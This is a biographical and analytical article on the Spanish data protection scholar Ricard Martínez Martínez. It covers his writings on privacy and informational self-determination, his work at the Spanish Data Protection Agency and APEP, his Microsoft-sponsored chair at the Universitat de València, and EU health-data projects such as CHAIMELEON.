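# Ricard Martínez Martínez, Spanish scholar of data protection law: career, publications and advisory work

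## Legal education, doctorate and early work on privacy

Ricard Martínez Martínez is a Spanish constitutional lawyer who specialises in data protection law. He teaches at the Universitat de València and directs its Microsoft-sponsored chair for privacy and digital transformation. Earlier he ran the studies area of the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD), the independent authority that enforces data protection law, and was president of the Spanish Professional Privacy Association (APEP). The university's *Director of the Chair* page also lists him as one of the five rapporteurs of the Digital Rights Charter, a non-binding government document from 2021 that sets out rights in digital settings.

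Martínez's early work was part of a dispute about why the law should protect personal data. One view is that collecting and using data intrudes on private life. The other, which lawyers call informational self-determination, is that people have a right to decide who may use information about them and for what purpose, whether or not it is private. Spanish legislators and judges were still working out their position while Martínez trained.

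### The Spanish law of personal data

Article 18.4 of the Spanish Constitution of 1978 requires the legislature to limit the use of computing in order to protect citizens' honour, their personal and family intimacy and the full exercise of their rights. The clause does not mention personal data or any right over them. In *De la «libertad informática» a la constitucionalización de nuevos derechos digitales (1978-2018)*, Rallo Lombarte (2017) calls this way of bringing computing into the Constitution equivocal. Intimacy (*intimidad*) is also a narrow term. Garcia Beato (1998) contrasts it with *privacidad*, which covers facts that may mean little individually but form a portrait of the person when linked.

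Spain's parliament did not pass a data protection statute until 1992. The constitutional scholar Pablo Lucas Murillo de la Cueva, an early defender of informational self-determination in Spain, attributes the law to the country's entry into the Schengen area, which required rules on personal data, rather than to any concern for liberty (*Perspectivas del derecho a la autodeterminación informativa*, 2007). The AEPD has existed since 1994. Organic Law 15/1999 (LOPD) replaced the 1992 statute and remained Spain's main data protection law for almost two decades.

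On 30 November 2000, in judgment 292/2000, the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the LOPD and held that Article 18.4 contains a fundamental right to data protection, separate from the right to intimacy. This right gives each person the power to control their personal data and what others do with them. The Court reached this conclusion by interpreting the article in light of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on the automated processing of personal data. Also in 2000, the European Union made a similar distinction in its Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers respect for private life in Article 7 and data protection in Article 8.

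The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Regulation (EU) 2016/679, has applied since 25 May 2018. Under the older rules the authorities mostly reacted to breaches, whereas the GDPR makes organisations assess the risks of their data processing beforehand. It also requires data protection by design, which means building legal safeguards into a system while it is being planned, and gives an established role to the data protection officer, who advises an organisation on the law and monitors its compliance. Rallo Lombarte (2019), in *El nuevo derecho de protección de datos*, argues that the GDPR has moved the constitutional basis of the right to data protection from Spain to Europe, and that the national legislature can now only adapt and complete the European text. Spain's data protection law, Organic Law 3/2018 (LOPDGDD), does this and adds a list of digital rights in its Title X.

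### Degrees, cameras and police files

Martínez Martínez took all his degrees at the Universitat de València. His CV of December 2021 dates the law degree to 21 July 1993, a diploma in European Community law to 30 June 1998 and the doctorate in constitutional law to 31 January 2004. On 14 June 2005 the university's governing council awarded him the law faculty's extraordinary doctoral prize, a distinction that Spanish faculties reserve for outstanding theses.

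His CV lists him as vice-rector for students, with a seat on the university's governing board, from 22 June 1994 to 26 July 1996. A vice-rector in a Spanish university belongs to the rector's team and takes charge of one area of policy. Rectors usually choose senior teaching staff, so the appointment is surprising for someone who had graduated eleven months before. The evidence for it is his own CV, though two other entries there are consistent with it. He joined the board of trustees of the university's general foundation in March 1995 and, in October, a provisional committee that took over the powers of its "Five Centuries" board.

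His first publications dealt with police cameras. The state had set out the legal framework for them shortly before, in the *Ley Orgánica 4/1997, de 4 de agosto* (1997), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette. The implementing regulation appeared there on 19 April 1999. Under these rules, a special commission reports on every request for a fixed police camera in a public place, and the authorities may not approve a camera that the commission finds contrary to the law's criteria. Martínez published two articles on video surveillance in 1999, one for general readers in the magazine *Claves de razón práctica* and the other in a legal publisher's series on the Constitutional Court.

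In 2000 he turned from filming to the files that police keep afterwards. One article examined the AEPD's control over the computerised files of the state security forces. Another reviewed decisions by the Italian data protection authority on police data files and image archives, and a third compared the two countries. The book *Tecnologías de la información, policía y constitución* ("Information technologies, police and constitution") followed in 2001, together with a chapter on how Europol, the EU's police agency, passes personal data to countries outside the Union. His CV also lists work between February 2003 and July 2004 on VERA 2, a European project on enforcing traffic law by video, which included drafting a text for a future directive at the Commission's request. From January 2002 the university also employed him as a technician for data protection and databases.

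### The essay of 2003

As a doctoral candidate, Martínez wrote an essay in Catalan for a 2003 university prize, *Vida privada a la societat de la informació* ("Private life in the information society"). The eight-page essay begins with a short history of the internet for readers who may know little about it. The legal argument comes later and has several steps.

Martínez first argues that internet services only look free, because users give personal information in exchange. Some of this information is easy to see. He invites readers to type his name into Google, where they will soon find out where he works and piece together a short CV. The less visible information, which is worth more to companies, consists of the number that identifies a computer on the network, the log files on servers and the cookies on the user's machine. His main example is DoubleClick, an advertising firm that assigned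 an identification number to a browsing session and stored it with the user's country and postcode, the browser and operating system, the time and day of the week, and sometimes the size and turnover of the company from which the person was browsing.

Martínez next argues that such a firm need not know anyone's name, because a trail without a name still reveals preferences, including political and sexual ones, once someone puts it in context. He adds that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments intercepted electronic communications with very little control and connected cameras to biometric sensors. Anyone with enough money could buy comparable equipment, so private parties and undemocratic states could use it too.

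Next he asks what private life is for, drawing on two American legal scholars. He takes from Robert Post the idea that people form their relationships and their political and religious convictions in a private space, and that the border of that space also helps to maintain the rules of social life. He also uses Paul Schwartz's point that people adjust what they reveal of their preferences to the social pressure they feel. Someone who loses control over personal information therefore also loses some freedom to form and express convictions.

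From this Martínez concludes that private life is central to protecting all the other rights, a claim that organised his research. Uses of personal data can affect many different rights, but he argues that every case involves an earlier, instrumental act, which generally affects private life. Since this effect is general but not universal, his argument leaves room for a harmful use of data that never affects private life.

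He also argues that the law has to protect more than the few personal, family and sexual matters that older theories called intimacy. It should take into account what someone does with information and how they use the results, because people can draw private conclusions from public facts that seem trivial. It must also recognise some privacy in public places because of powerful cameras and microphones.

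Martínez treats private life as the central right, but in the same essay he welcomes judgment 292/2000 and calls the separate right to data protection the fundamental pillar for protecting personal information. He does not explain how these two claims fit together. The most natural reading is that private life is the interest at stake and data protection is the legal instrument that defends it.

He doubts how well the right works. It is based on consent, but companies make handing over data a condition of service or bury it in standard contract terms, so users have no practical way to refuse. The state often needs no consent at all. The LOPD let the police process data without it, even data on ideology. Another statute made internet providers retain traffic data for public security, and a reform of local government law gave police almost automatic access to the data of immigrants on municipal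 registers.

### A police image file as a test

Suppose police film several demonstrations, store the pictures and later identify the people in them. Months afterwards, an officer uses this file to turn a woman back on her way to another march. She has lost her freedom of assembly, but on Martínez's account the damage began when police collected the pictures and linked them to names. In *Videovigilancia y Constitución*, Pajares Montolío similarly argues that cameras are dangerous because they extend control beyond what human senses can perceive and let the watcher accumulate and process the recordings.

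If the law protected only intimacy, the woman would probably lose at the first step, because she walked through a public square. Martínez can help her by insisting that some privacy survives in public, but with the Court's separate right she doesn't need that argument. According to *Nuevas tecnologías, videovigilancia, derecho a la protección de datos*, the judgment took the LOPD's definition of personal data, any information about an identified or identifiable person, as the object of the fundamental right, and a picture meets that definition whenever it allows someone to identify the person in it. She can therefore object to the file without proving that it contains anything private. The separate right is the stronger legal tool here, and Martínez's premise explains why such files are dangerous, but the woman doesn't have to rely on it to complain about them.

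In his defence of informational self-determination, Lucas Murillo de la Cueva recognises two lawful grounds for using someone's data: consent and a statute. Police do not ask demonstrators for consent, so this file needs a statute. But he argues that a lawful ground does not end the person's control, because she can still find out that the file exists, see what it holds on her, have errors corrected and improper data deleted, object on certain grounds, escape harm from decisions based solely on computer profiles, obtain compensation, and call on a specialised authority for protection.

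In principle, this is a good answer to the view that the right consists of little more than consent, but the police file is a hard case for it. In the essay, Martínez complains that the 1997 law on police cameras provides only limited control after the event, and that the LOPD almost entirely removes camera recordings and anti-terrorist data from the AEPD's supervision. Mitjans Perelló (2010) observes that the LOPD singles out police camera images and sounds in the provision that defines its scope. The woman in the example therefore has a fundamental right but little help from the specialised authority that is supposed to make it effective. Lucas Murillo himself found in 2007 that the public administrations' compliance was unsatisfactory after almost fifteen years of legislation, and he noted that few citizens brought complaints.

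The police file does not really separate the two theories, because both condemn it. The list of properties that politicians acquire while in office, discussed at the end of the essay, is a better test. The list consists of personal data, so a right of control covers it, and Martínez complains that the LOPD shields it from the public while cameras record ordinary citizens everywhere. Someone who starts from private life can reply that there is only a weak case for keeping this wealth secret, while someone who starts from control has to look for an exception. This is the strongest reason in the essay for keeping private life at the centre, and it is unrelated to the claim about instrumental acts.

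European case law gives some support to each side. Lucas Murillo de la Cueva counts *Amann v. Switzerland* and *Rotaru v. Romania*, two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights from 2000, among the steps towards an independent right to data protection. Both concerned information that state security bodies held on individuals. But the court decided them under the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no separate clause on data.

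### The book of 2004

In the year of his doctorate, Martínez published his longest treatment of the subject, *Una aproximación crítica a la autodeterminación informativa* ("A critical approach to informational self-determination"). The Madrid publisher Civitas issued the 403-page book in a series of data protection monographs, in association with the data protection agency of the Madrid region. Its bibliography fills more than twenty pages.

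In his survey of the reception of judgment 292/2000, Lucas Murillo de la Cueva reported that some critics objected to the article in which the Court had located the new right, or to the terms in which it had recognised it, and he cited Martínez's book for this. Lucas Murillo de la Cueva did not share the objection. In *El derecho a la autodeterminación informativa y la protección de datos personales* (2008), he held that Article 18.4 had implicitly contained the right before the Court recognised it.

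Martínez continued to work on police files after his doctorate. In November 2004 the regional data protection agencies met at the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid, and the proceedings include his paper on police files and the Constitution. In 2007, the year he joined the AEPD, he spoke at a congress on internet, law and politics. According to notes taken there by Peña-López (2007), he was still worried about consent, because data are so valuable that companies design procedures which users accept blindly. He added that the right to data protection could be read so broadly that it might cover almost anything.

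## Work at the data protection agency and in the privacy profession

While he wrote about consent and police files, Martínez also had a job that dealt with the more practical problem of how an organisation can give people the control over their data that they are legally entitled to. His CV lists him as the Universitat de València's technician for data protection and databases from January 2002 to September 2010, and again from March 2013 to August 2017. He monitored the university's databases and brought them into line with the LOPD, assessed new projects such as cameras, proposed security rules, answered users' questions and trained staff.

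One result was a set of rules on personal use of the university's computers. In December 2004 the Madrid region's data protection agency gave it a special mention in a prize for good practice in European public administrations. In 2005 and 2006 he worked with the consultancy Audedatos on software to help organisations manage data protection. He tried this again on a larger scale at the AEPD.

### The regulation of 2007

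From May 2006 to February 2007, Martínez sat as an expert on the Justice Ministry group that drafted the regulation implementing the LOPD, which became Royal Decree 1720/2007 of 21 December. He does not claim to have written any particular provision. The LOPD required organisations to take whatever security measures were necessary given the technology, the nature of the data and the risks, a rule against which a technician cannot easily check a database. According to the AEPD's *25 años de la Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2018), the need for a regulation arose while José Luis Piñar headed the agency, and the text was published under Artemi Rallo Lombarte.

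The general duty of security stayed in force, and the regulation set out detailed security measures at the three levels already used in a 1999 decree. Every file had to meet the basic level. Files on matters such as tax, creditworthiness or administrative offences had to meet the medium level, and files on health, ideology, religion, union membership, racial origin or sex life had to meet the high level. One exception covered payroll offices that deducted union fees, which did not have to meet the high level if they used the membership information only to pass on the money.

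Fixed levels are easy to check, but they depend mostly on the kind of data and much less on how the data are used. In his 2003 essay, Martínez had argued that trivial facts can reveal private matters when combined. The regulation addressed this concern only partly, by placing files that could be used to evaluate a person's personality or behaviour at the medium level, below medical records.

It also set conditions for reporting someone to a register of bad debtors. The debt had to be specific, due, unpaid and no more than six years old. The creditor had to demand payment first, warn the debtor about the register and be able to prove it had done both. A clerk can check these conditions one by one, which is much easier than deciding whether an entry is fair.

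Martínez explained the new rules in two long articles in 2007 and 2008. He then edited a commentary on the LOPD and its regulation, which Tirant lo Blanch published in 2009. The Universitat de València's research portal also credits his colleague María Belén Cardona Rubert with work on the book.

### The studies area of the AEPD

Martínez joined the AEPD on 1 May 2007 and coordinated its studies area until 30 June 2011, under Rallo as the agency's director. The duties he lists include internal seminars, annual open sessions, publications and guides, but not inspections or fines.

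The agency needed ways to explain the law to many people at once. According to *25 años*, the AEPD received 72,650 enquiries in 2008 and 134,635 in 2011. The agency's staff grew from 103 to 147 in 2008 and then hardly changed until 2017, so by 2011 there were about 900 enquiries a year for each employee.

Martínez directed five guides in 2008 and 2009. The first was for organisations that keep files, and another set out children's rights and their parents' duties. The others covered video surveillance, employment and internet use. Video surveillance was an urgent subject because the agency's inspections of it had risen by more than 400% in 2007. The employment guide, the AEPD's *La protección de datos en las relaciones laborales*, also described a free online system for employers to register their files, with simplified forms for payroll and cameras.

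He coordinated seven books for specialists, which the agency published with Thomson Reuters Aranzadi between 2008 and 2010. Their subjects ranged from medical research to identity theft. He also coordinated the content of the 31st international conference of data protection authorities, which the AEPD hosted in Madrid from 4 to 6 November 2009. At the time, the agency was working with other European authorities towards international privacy standards.

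Social networks and cloud computing were harder to fit into this kind of guidance, because users of a social network publish information about each other, and a company that uses cloud computing keeps its data on another firm's machines, perhaps abroad. Martínez contributed to a 2009 study of social networks by the AEPD and INTECO, the state institute for communication technologies. He and Rallo edited a book on social networks and the law in 2010, and Martínez edited another on cloud computing in 2012.

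### How Evalúa worked

Between 2008 and 2010 Martínez led the development of Evalúa, an online tool that let organisations check their own compliance with the LOPD. *EVALUA*, a description the AEPD wrote for public administrations, explains that the tool consisted of two multiple-choice tests, one on the law for the person responsible for a file and one on security measures for the security officer. Both were anonymous because the agency wanted answers that reflected the real situation. Users who needed to look something up could stop and return later with a code.

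The legal test had six stages:

1. Whether the organisation has registered its files with the AEPD.
2. What it tells people when it collects their data, and whether it has their consent or another legal ground.
3. Whether the data are accurate, up to date and no more than it needs, and whether staff keep them secret.
4. How it responds when people ask to see, correct or delete their data, or object to their use.
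5. Whether it passes data to others, uses outside contractors or sends data abroad.
6. Which security level applies, and whether it has a written security document.

The second stage shows why organisations needed help. A town council can process residents' data without consent when it collects taxes, because it is exercising a public power, but it needs their consent when it gives them email accounts. An official who knew only that "the council doesn't need consent" would get the email case wrong.

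Users of the security test first entered the level of the file and whether it was automated, manual or mixed, and then saw only the questions that applied. A log of who had opened the file, for instance, mattered only at the high level. Each test produced a PDF report that set out the law's requirements and listed the deficiencies. The report did not bind the AEPD, so a good result gave no protection against a later inspection.

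The legal test was based on the guide for organisations that keep files, which Martínez had directed, and the security test included an audit checklist from another AEPD guide. The agency had turned the statute and the government's regulation into guides, and then into questions that a non-lawyer could answer. But the quality of the answers depended on the user's knowledge. Because the tests were anonymous, users could admit failures more easily, but the agency could not follow up.

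In 2010 the AEPD sent a questionnaire to more than 600 hospitals, and 92% replied. The vast majority had a security document, but many of the measures were poorly applied, and there was too little control over who opened medical records. The Evalúa test asked about both the document and the measures, so it could reveal this gap, but only to someone who knew what happened on the wards. The agency sensibly recommended that the people who worked with the data take part.

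### President of the privacy association

Privacy specialists founded APEP at the Universidad Complutense in Madrid on 4 June 2009. According to a notice on the Universitat de València's website, they wanted codes of ethics, public recognition of their profession and certificates of competence, which did not yet exist. Martínez was a member from the start. He became president in June 2011, the month he left the AEPD, and served until May 2016.

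Martínez reformed APEP's certificate for consultants, auditors and security officers, and added one for data protection officers at junior and expert level. Certification helps businesses choose a privacy adviser, since they usually know too little to tell a good one from a bad one. The certification committee's general document on the scheme is dated July 2014 (APEP, 2014). Martínez wanted the scheme to be independent of the association's board, with certifiers chosen by open competition. Without that independence, APEP would have been judging the competence of people whose interests it existed to promote.

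The certificate has never been a requirement for practising. The GDPR requires organisations to choose a data protection officer for their professional qualities and expert knowledge, but does not specify how candidates must prove these. APEP (2023) later introduced a new scheme with junior and senior grades and an independent committee, but some public bodies issue tenders that recognise only other certificates. In APEP's *Candidatura Miguel Recio* (2025), the candidates for the association's board promised to prepare model complaints against such tenders.

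Under Martínez, APEP also co-founded CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations, on 7 September 2011. In April 2012, while the GDPR was still a proposal, the two bodies sent the EU authorities a joint contribution on the role of the data protection officer. The GDPR established that role, though not necessarily because of their contribution.

Martínez no longer leads the association. Miguel Recio won its presidency in July 2025 with almost 60% of the vote, in what APEP (2025) described as its first contested election. Martínez joined its academic committee in 2017 and was still a member in December 2021.

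### The campaign against "zero-cost" compliance

As president, Martínez also campaigned against consultancies that offered compliance with the LOPD at "zero cost". The practice continued after both his presidency and the LOPD had ended. The fullest official account of it, the AEPD's *¿Qué es el denominado 'coste cero'?*, appeared in 2019, three years after he left office.

In the scheme, a consultancy typically offers a small firm full compliance for a very low price or for nothing. Spanish firms can recover the cost of staff training through rebates on their social security contributions, so the consultancy presents its work as a training course and public funds pay for it. The client may receive only a set of pre-filled forms.

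Nobody has examined what data the client holds or how it uses them, so it may still be breaking data protection law, for which the AEPD can fine it. Misusing training funds can bring a separate fine of 626 to 187,515 euros, and the firm may have to repay the money. Training is exempt from VAT, whereas compliance advice is taxed at 21%, so falsely labelling advice as training can also lead to a penalty of at least half the unpaid tax.

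Sales methods have also drawn objections. Some sellers frighten small firms with the prospect of fines, use the AEPD's logo or falsely claim that every business must have a data protection officer. A 2018 complaint to the AEPD alleged that many of these offers were also sent without the firms' consent, which would mean the sellers were breaking privacy rules themselves.

APEP had a commercial interest in this campaign, since its members compete with the cheap consultancies. A low price is also not a sufficient objection by itself, because the AEPD offers a free tool of its own, Facilita. Users answer three screens of questions, and the tool generates contract clauses, a record of processing and a list of minimum security measures. The result is fairly similar to a set of standard forms. But Facilita is only for low-risk processing, and the AEPD tells other users to carry out a risk analysis.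 The case against zero-cost offers is therefore strongest where it concerns deception and the misuse of training money, and weaker as a general objection to standard documents, which may be enough for a small shop with a customer list.

### Transparency, universities and town councils

From November 2015 to December 2016 Martínez headed the transparency service of the Diputación de València, the provincial council. He managed the service's staff and budget, advised the council's other departments, set common criteria for them and helped the province's municipalities with their own projects. In the last three months of 2016 he organised five public events, one of them on the conflict between transparency and data protection. He had already written about this conflict in his 2003 essay, where he complained that under the LOPD the public could not see politicians' assets.

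He returned to data protection in November 2017 as the Valencia rector's academic delegate for the subject, a post he held until 21 May 2018, four days before the GDPR began to apply. He then worked as data protection officer for the universities of Valladolid, Burgos, Salamanca and La Laguna. The Universidad de Burgos' *¿Qué es el Delegado de Protección de Datos?* explains that the officer takes no instructions on how to do the job, reports to the highest level of management and may be an outside contractor.

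The Valladolid contract, which ran from July 2018 to February 2019, covered the introduction of the GDPR and the services of a data protection officer. Combining the two is practical for a university without its own specialists but can weaken the officer's independence, because the contractor may end up checking its own work.

Martínez Martínez set out his approach in a set of slides for university managers, *Implicaciones laborales en el ámbito universitario de la nueva normativa*. Managers first define a project's purpose, scope and technology, and identify the people it affects. They then analyse the risks, decide whether they need a formal impact assessment and build safeguards into the design. They also train staff, including senior management, and keep repeating the process after the system is in use.

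A university that wants to install cameras where its staff work must tell them beforehand, keep the cameras out of changing rooms, toilets and canteens, and normally delete the pictures within a month. It may record sound only if there is a significant security risk. How much it must tell staff is less certain. The slides cite a 2013 Constitutional Court judgment about the University of Seville, where the problem was a lack of prior information, and a 2016 judgment that accepted a general notice on a sign. A checklist can remind the manager to inform staff, but someone still has to follow the case law to know what counts as informing them.

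At least two of these appointments have ended. The Valladolid contract expired in 2019. Martínez was part of a team that had a contract with Burgos from March 2021 to March 2022, and Burgos now uses a consultancy from Oviedo. Neither he nor a shorter CV published by the Universidad Europea gives dates for Salamanca and La Laguna. The data protection officer at his own university, the Universitat de València, is Javier Plaza Penadés, according to its *Data Protection officer* page.

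Martínez also advised the technology committee of CRUE, the association of Spanish university rectors, from April 2015, and later coordinated its group on a code of conduct. Under the GDPR, such a code lets a sector set more detailed rules for its own circumstances. The group also planned compliance tools and staff training. In October 2021 he took on a representative role in CRUE's working group of data protection officers. He is not among the seven contributors to *Guía orientativa para la formalización de encargos de tratamiento de datos personales* (Díaz, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2024), a later guide on contracts with outside data processors.

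In 2017 he joined a working group of the Spanish Federation of Municipalities and Provinces (FEMP). The group produced a guide to adapting local government to the GDPR and, in May 2020, answers to common questions about personal data during the Covid-19 pandemic. His CV listed his work for both CRUE and FEMP as ongoing in December 2021.

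## Teaching at Valencia and the privacy chair

Martínez came late to a full-time academic post, thirteen years after his doctorate. On 1 September 2017, the day after his technical job at the Universitat de València ended, the university appointed him *profesor ayudante doctor* in constitutional law, a fixed-term post for lecturers with a doctorate. On 15 January 2020 he became *profesor contratado doctor*, a permanent post held under an employment contract, whereas full professors are civil servants. Spain's 2023 universities law replaced that grade with *profesor permanente laboral*, the category under which the university lists him.

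Martínez Martínez has taught constitutional law at the university and data protection to people who handle personal data at work. He lists a basic self-study course for the provincial council of Barcelona in December 2017 and another for Valencia's city council in autumn 2019. In late 2020 he trained research and data analysis technicians for the research foundation of La Fe, a large public hospital in Valencia.

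He also directed a master's degree in data protection at the Universidad Internacional de La Rioja (UNIR), a private university that teaches mainly online. On 8 June 2017 APEP awarded the degree its prize for academic institutions and gave Martínez another for his academic career. He had signed a cooperation agreement with UNIR on APEP's behalf in 2015 and stepped down as the association's president a year before the awards. He also lists running the 2017 congress, where APEP presented the prizes, among his work for the association. The awards are evidence of his standing among Spanish privacy specialists, but they are hardly an outside assessment of the course.

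### How a sponsored chair works

The Spanish word *cátedra*, like the English "chair", can mean a full professorship or a sponsored chair. A full professor, or *catedrático*, belongs to the state teaching corps. Candidates need official accreditation and must then win a public competition, such as the one announced in the Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Resolución de 10 de noviembre de 2025, de la Universitat de València* (2025). A sponsored chair is a programme of events, training and research that an outside body pays for. Directing one does not make someone a full professor, and Martínez directs his as a contract lecturer.

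The Universitat de València adopted its rules for these programmes, the *Reglament per a la creació i funcionament de les càtedres*, in October 2017 and amended them in November 2023. A sponsor normally pays at least 30,000 euros a year. At least 60% of the money must go to activities of general interest, such as seminars, student grants, prizes and publications. The rest can fund other work that the university and sponsor agree on, including joint research and studies of the kind a company could also commission by ordinary contract.

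A committee with equal numbers from the university and the sponsor approves the chair's lines of work, annual programme and budget. It can also propose a director, whom the rector appoints. The director drafts the programme, carries it out and publishes a yearly report. Martínez took over the privacy chair on 12 December 2016, almost nine months before he became a lecturer. The rule that assistant lecturers may co-direct a chair only under a permanent member of staff dates from 2023.

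### Privacy as an engine of change

The university publicly presented the new chair on 16 February 2017. The Universitat de València's *Chair for Privacy and Digital Transformation Microsoft-UV* states that the chair's vision is to show the value of privacy in driving digital transformation that respects fundamental rights. Its mission is to get companies and public bodies to think about and commit to privacy when they change how they work.

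Privacy safeguards help transformation go ahead by building trust. If patients believe that a hospital protects their records, they have less reason to object when it digitises them or lets researchers use them. This argument is useful with a manager who regards data protection as a cost. It works best when both the organisation and the people concerned stand to gain, and is little help to the demonstrators in a police image file, who would prefer the file not to exist. Sometimes protecting people means abandoning the project, and an organisation that values privacy only because it speeds up projects will be slow to accept that.

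The chair covered health research from its first year. In June 2017 it held a conference on privacy, health and big data. The Universitat de València's *Programme* for a session with researchers lists Bernat Soria, of an Andalusian centre for molecular biology and regenerative medicine, as introducing the debate, followed by a data scientist and a professor of medicine discussing what researchers need. The chair ran a webinar with APEP on Covid-19 research strategies in July 2020, and a seminar comparing health research in Europe and the United States in November 2021.

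In autumn 2022 it turned to the European Health Data Space, then a proposed EU law on sharing health records between countries. Part of the proposal covered secondary use, meaning the use of patient data for research, policy or product development rather than for the patient's own care. The university said the seminar aimed to exchange ideas on health research and on what large data repositories require.

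The events on artificial intelligence began with CafeterIA, a series of online discussions. The first, on 3 May 2021, dealt with AI in prenatal medicine, and one in June with ethical principles for developing and using AI. In July the chair took up AI in police and criminal investigations, which is close to the subject of Martínez's first publications. On 25 and 26 January 2024, it held a meeting on the economics of AI and the challenges of the EU AI Act with another of the university's sponsored chairs, which the technology company Minsait supports (Universitat de València, 2024). The Act, adopted later that year, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk.

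The public record is much thinner after that meeting. The university lists a talk by Martínez on open data in cities on 16 October 2024. On 28 January 2025 the Spanish government's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), published a podcast on the AI Act with him and the computational linguist Carmen Torrijos, and introduced him as the chair's director. This is weak evidence of activity in 2025, because the podcast's description refers to the Act entering into force "this year", which was 2024. The list of events may also be short only because nobody has updated a website, so it is not a reliable guide to what the chair did in 2025 and 2026.

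### Microsoft as sponsor and client

The Universitat de València names Microsoft as the chair's sponsor on its *Microsoft* page but doesn't say how much the company pays. In a university leaflet, Gabriel López, director of regulatory affairs at Microsoft Ibérica, says the company wants a space for reflection where people can identify the opportunities of digital transformation and deal responsibly with its risks. Speakers at one of the chair's events, a conference on health research, included Elene Grimme, a senior Microsoft lawyer, and Mar España Martí, then head of the AEPD, Spain's data protection regulator.

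Microsoft sells software and cloud services to hospitals, universities and governments, and data protection law affects how it can sell them. When companies fund legal research, the general worry is more that they will influence which questions get asked than that they will dictate the answers. A programme that needs its sponsor to renew may choose subjects on which the two agree, even without being told to. This is harder for readers to detect than a flaw in a published argument, because they can't easily see which topics the programme passed over.

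The university's rules deal with part of this problem. The sponsor cannot appoint the director, most of the money must go to activities of general interest, and the chair has to acknowledge its sponsor publicly. The university owns any equipment bought with the chair's money and, unless the parties agree otherwise, the rights to the chair's results. But the company has half the seats on the committee that approves the programme, and either side can end the collaboration. The rules do not specifically guarantee that researchers may publish conclusions the sponsor dislikes, so a lecturer has to rely on academic freedom, which Article 20 of the Spanish Constitution protects as *libertad de cátedra*.

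There is no evidence that Microsoft has influenced Martínez's conclusions. The chair also covered matters that affected the company. One recording, which the university dates to May 2019, is on Privacy Shield as a question of fundamental rights. Many American firms, including Microsoft, received personal data from Europe under Privacy Shield until the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2020. The speaker's position isn't clear from the title. It makes sense to keep the sponsorship in mind and judge his arguments on their merits, particularly where they favour large data platforms.

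Microsoft has also been a client of the university. From 28 May to 30 June 2018, starting three days after the GDPR began to apply, a team that included Martínez worked for Microsoft Ibérica on a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 27552. The company wanted to know whether the standard was suitable for demonstrating compliance with the GDPR and for certification under its Article 42. His CV lists him as a team member, not as the researcher in charge.

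Article 42 provides for voluntary certificates that help an organisation show that its processing of personal data complies with the regulation. A cloud provider has an interest in them because thousands of customers ask it for the same assurance, and it could give them all the same recognised certificate. The draft standard added privacy requirements to ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used standard for managing information security. An auditor applying this type of standard checks whether a company has a sound system for managing risks, with assigned responsibilities, written procedures and regular reviews.

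Article 42, however, covers processing operations, such as running a particular payroll service. A company can have a good management system and still run one service that collects too much data. The GDPR also requires certification bodies to meet ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, while auditors of management systems follow a different standard. The draft became ISO/IEC 27701 in 2019. It can help a company organise its compliance, but a certificate under it is not automatically a GDPR certificate. Martínez lists the commission in his CV without its result, so the contract is evidence of a commercial relationship but not of his position on this question.

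He had already worked on certification as a member of the ethics board of CRISP, a European project on certifying security products, from April 2014 to March 2017. Besides Microsoft, the companies that bought advice from him through the university included Pulso Informática, which makes pharmacy management software, and Salumedia Labs, for which the university worked on a privacy impact assessment in 2020. Outside these contracts, Martínez and Microsoft's Spanish subsidiary both took part in HealthData 29, a project on sharing health data.

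### A journal for practitioners

In January 2019 Martínez became director of *La Ley Privacidad*, a new online quarterly from the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer. It covers data protection, privacy and information security. Its team comes from regulators, universities, the courts and consultancies, and includes security specialists and data protection officers. Martínez describes its approach as eminently professional, combining academic quality with practical advice. He still listed the position as current in December 2021.

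The journal's timing was good. The GDPR had applied for seven months and the LOPDGDD had been in force for only a few weeks, so data protection officers had to make decisions before courts had interpreted much of either law. A quarterly can reach them faster than a book. People who apply the law, sell advice on it or answer to the regulator write much of the commentary. They have experience of how the rules work, but also a stake in how others interpret them.

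### European projects and the case of CHAIMELEON

Martínez also belongs to the university's institute for robotics and information technology, and his CV lists him as a responsible researcher for three projects under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme for 2014 to 2020. BodyPass, from 2018 to 2020, developed ways for different industries to exchange three-dimensional personal data, such as body scans. WellBased, planned for 2021 to 2025, studies how city policies on energy poverty affect health. He shares responsibility for the university's work on it with Juan José Martínez Durá. CHAIMELEON, which he dates from January 2020, aims to help bring AI tools for cancer care to market by collecting medical images from hospitals in several countries for developers to use in training and testing.

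In September 2022 he told a conference that researchers seeking European projects must include a work package, a separately planned part of the project, on protecting the data they use. His CV does not list his own tasks for CHAIMELEON, but the legal work such a project needs is fairly clear.

A hospital takes a chest scan to treat a patient. The GDPR requires a legal basis for reusing that scan for the project's software. Because a scan is health data, the project must also fit one of the exceptions to the general ban on processing such data, such as the patient's consent or scientific research under EU or national law.

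Spain's data protection law, the LOPDGDD, allows health research with pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the patient's identity. The people who do the coding and keep the key must be separate from the research team, the researchers must promise not to re-identify anyone, and an ethics committee must report on the project first. Hospitals elsewhere in the EU may face different conditions, so the lawyers need to check the rules in each country that supplies scans.

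Even with the patient's name removed, an image file usually carries other text, such as a date of birth, a hospital number and the date of the scan, and someone may be able to reconstruct a face from a detailed head scan. The GDPR still applies if people can trace the scan to the patient by means they are reasonably likely to use. Deleting every date would make tracing harder, but it would also hide how fast a tumour grew. Engineers can sometimes shift all of one patient's dates by the same interval, which preserves the gaps between scans. The lawyer then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and can't do so without understanding what the software needs.

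The partners must also settle who decides how the images are used, who only stores them, and who replies to a patient who objects. Large-scale processing of health data requires an impact assessment before it begins, which includes asking whether the project needs all the data. From January to May 2020, Martínez worked on a contract for La Fe's research institute that combined an impact assessment of its big data platform with security audits of the platform and its anonymisation system.

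Access for companies is harder to settle, because CHAIMELEON is meant to lead to products. A patient may be glad to help cancer research but dislike a private firm downloading the scans. The project could let approved developers work on the images inside a controlled system and take away only the trained software, but it would then have to check that the software doesn't reveal patient data. A firm that sells the resulting tool must comply with medical device law and, for many diagnostic tools, with the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These include showing where the training data came from and whether they suit the patients doctors will use the tool on. The project therefore has to document the origin of its scans in enough detail for a regulator, without giving developers enough to identify the patients.

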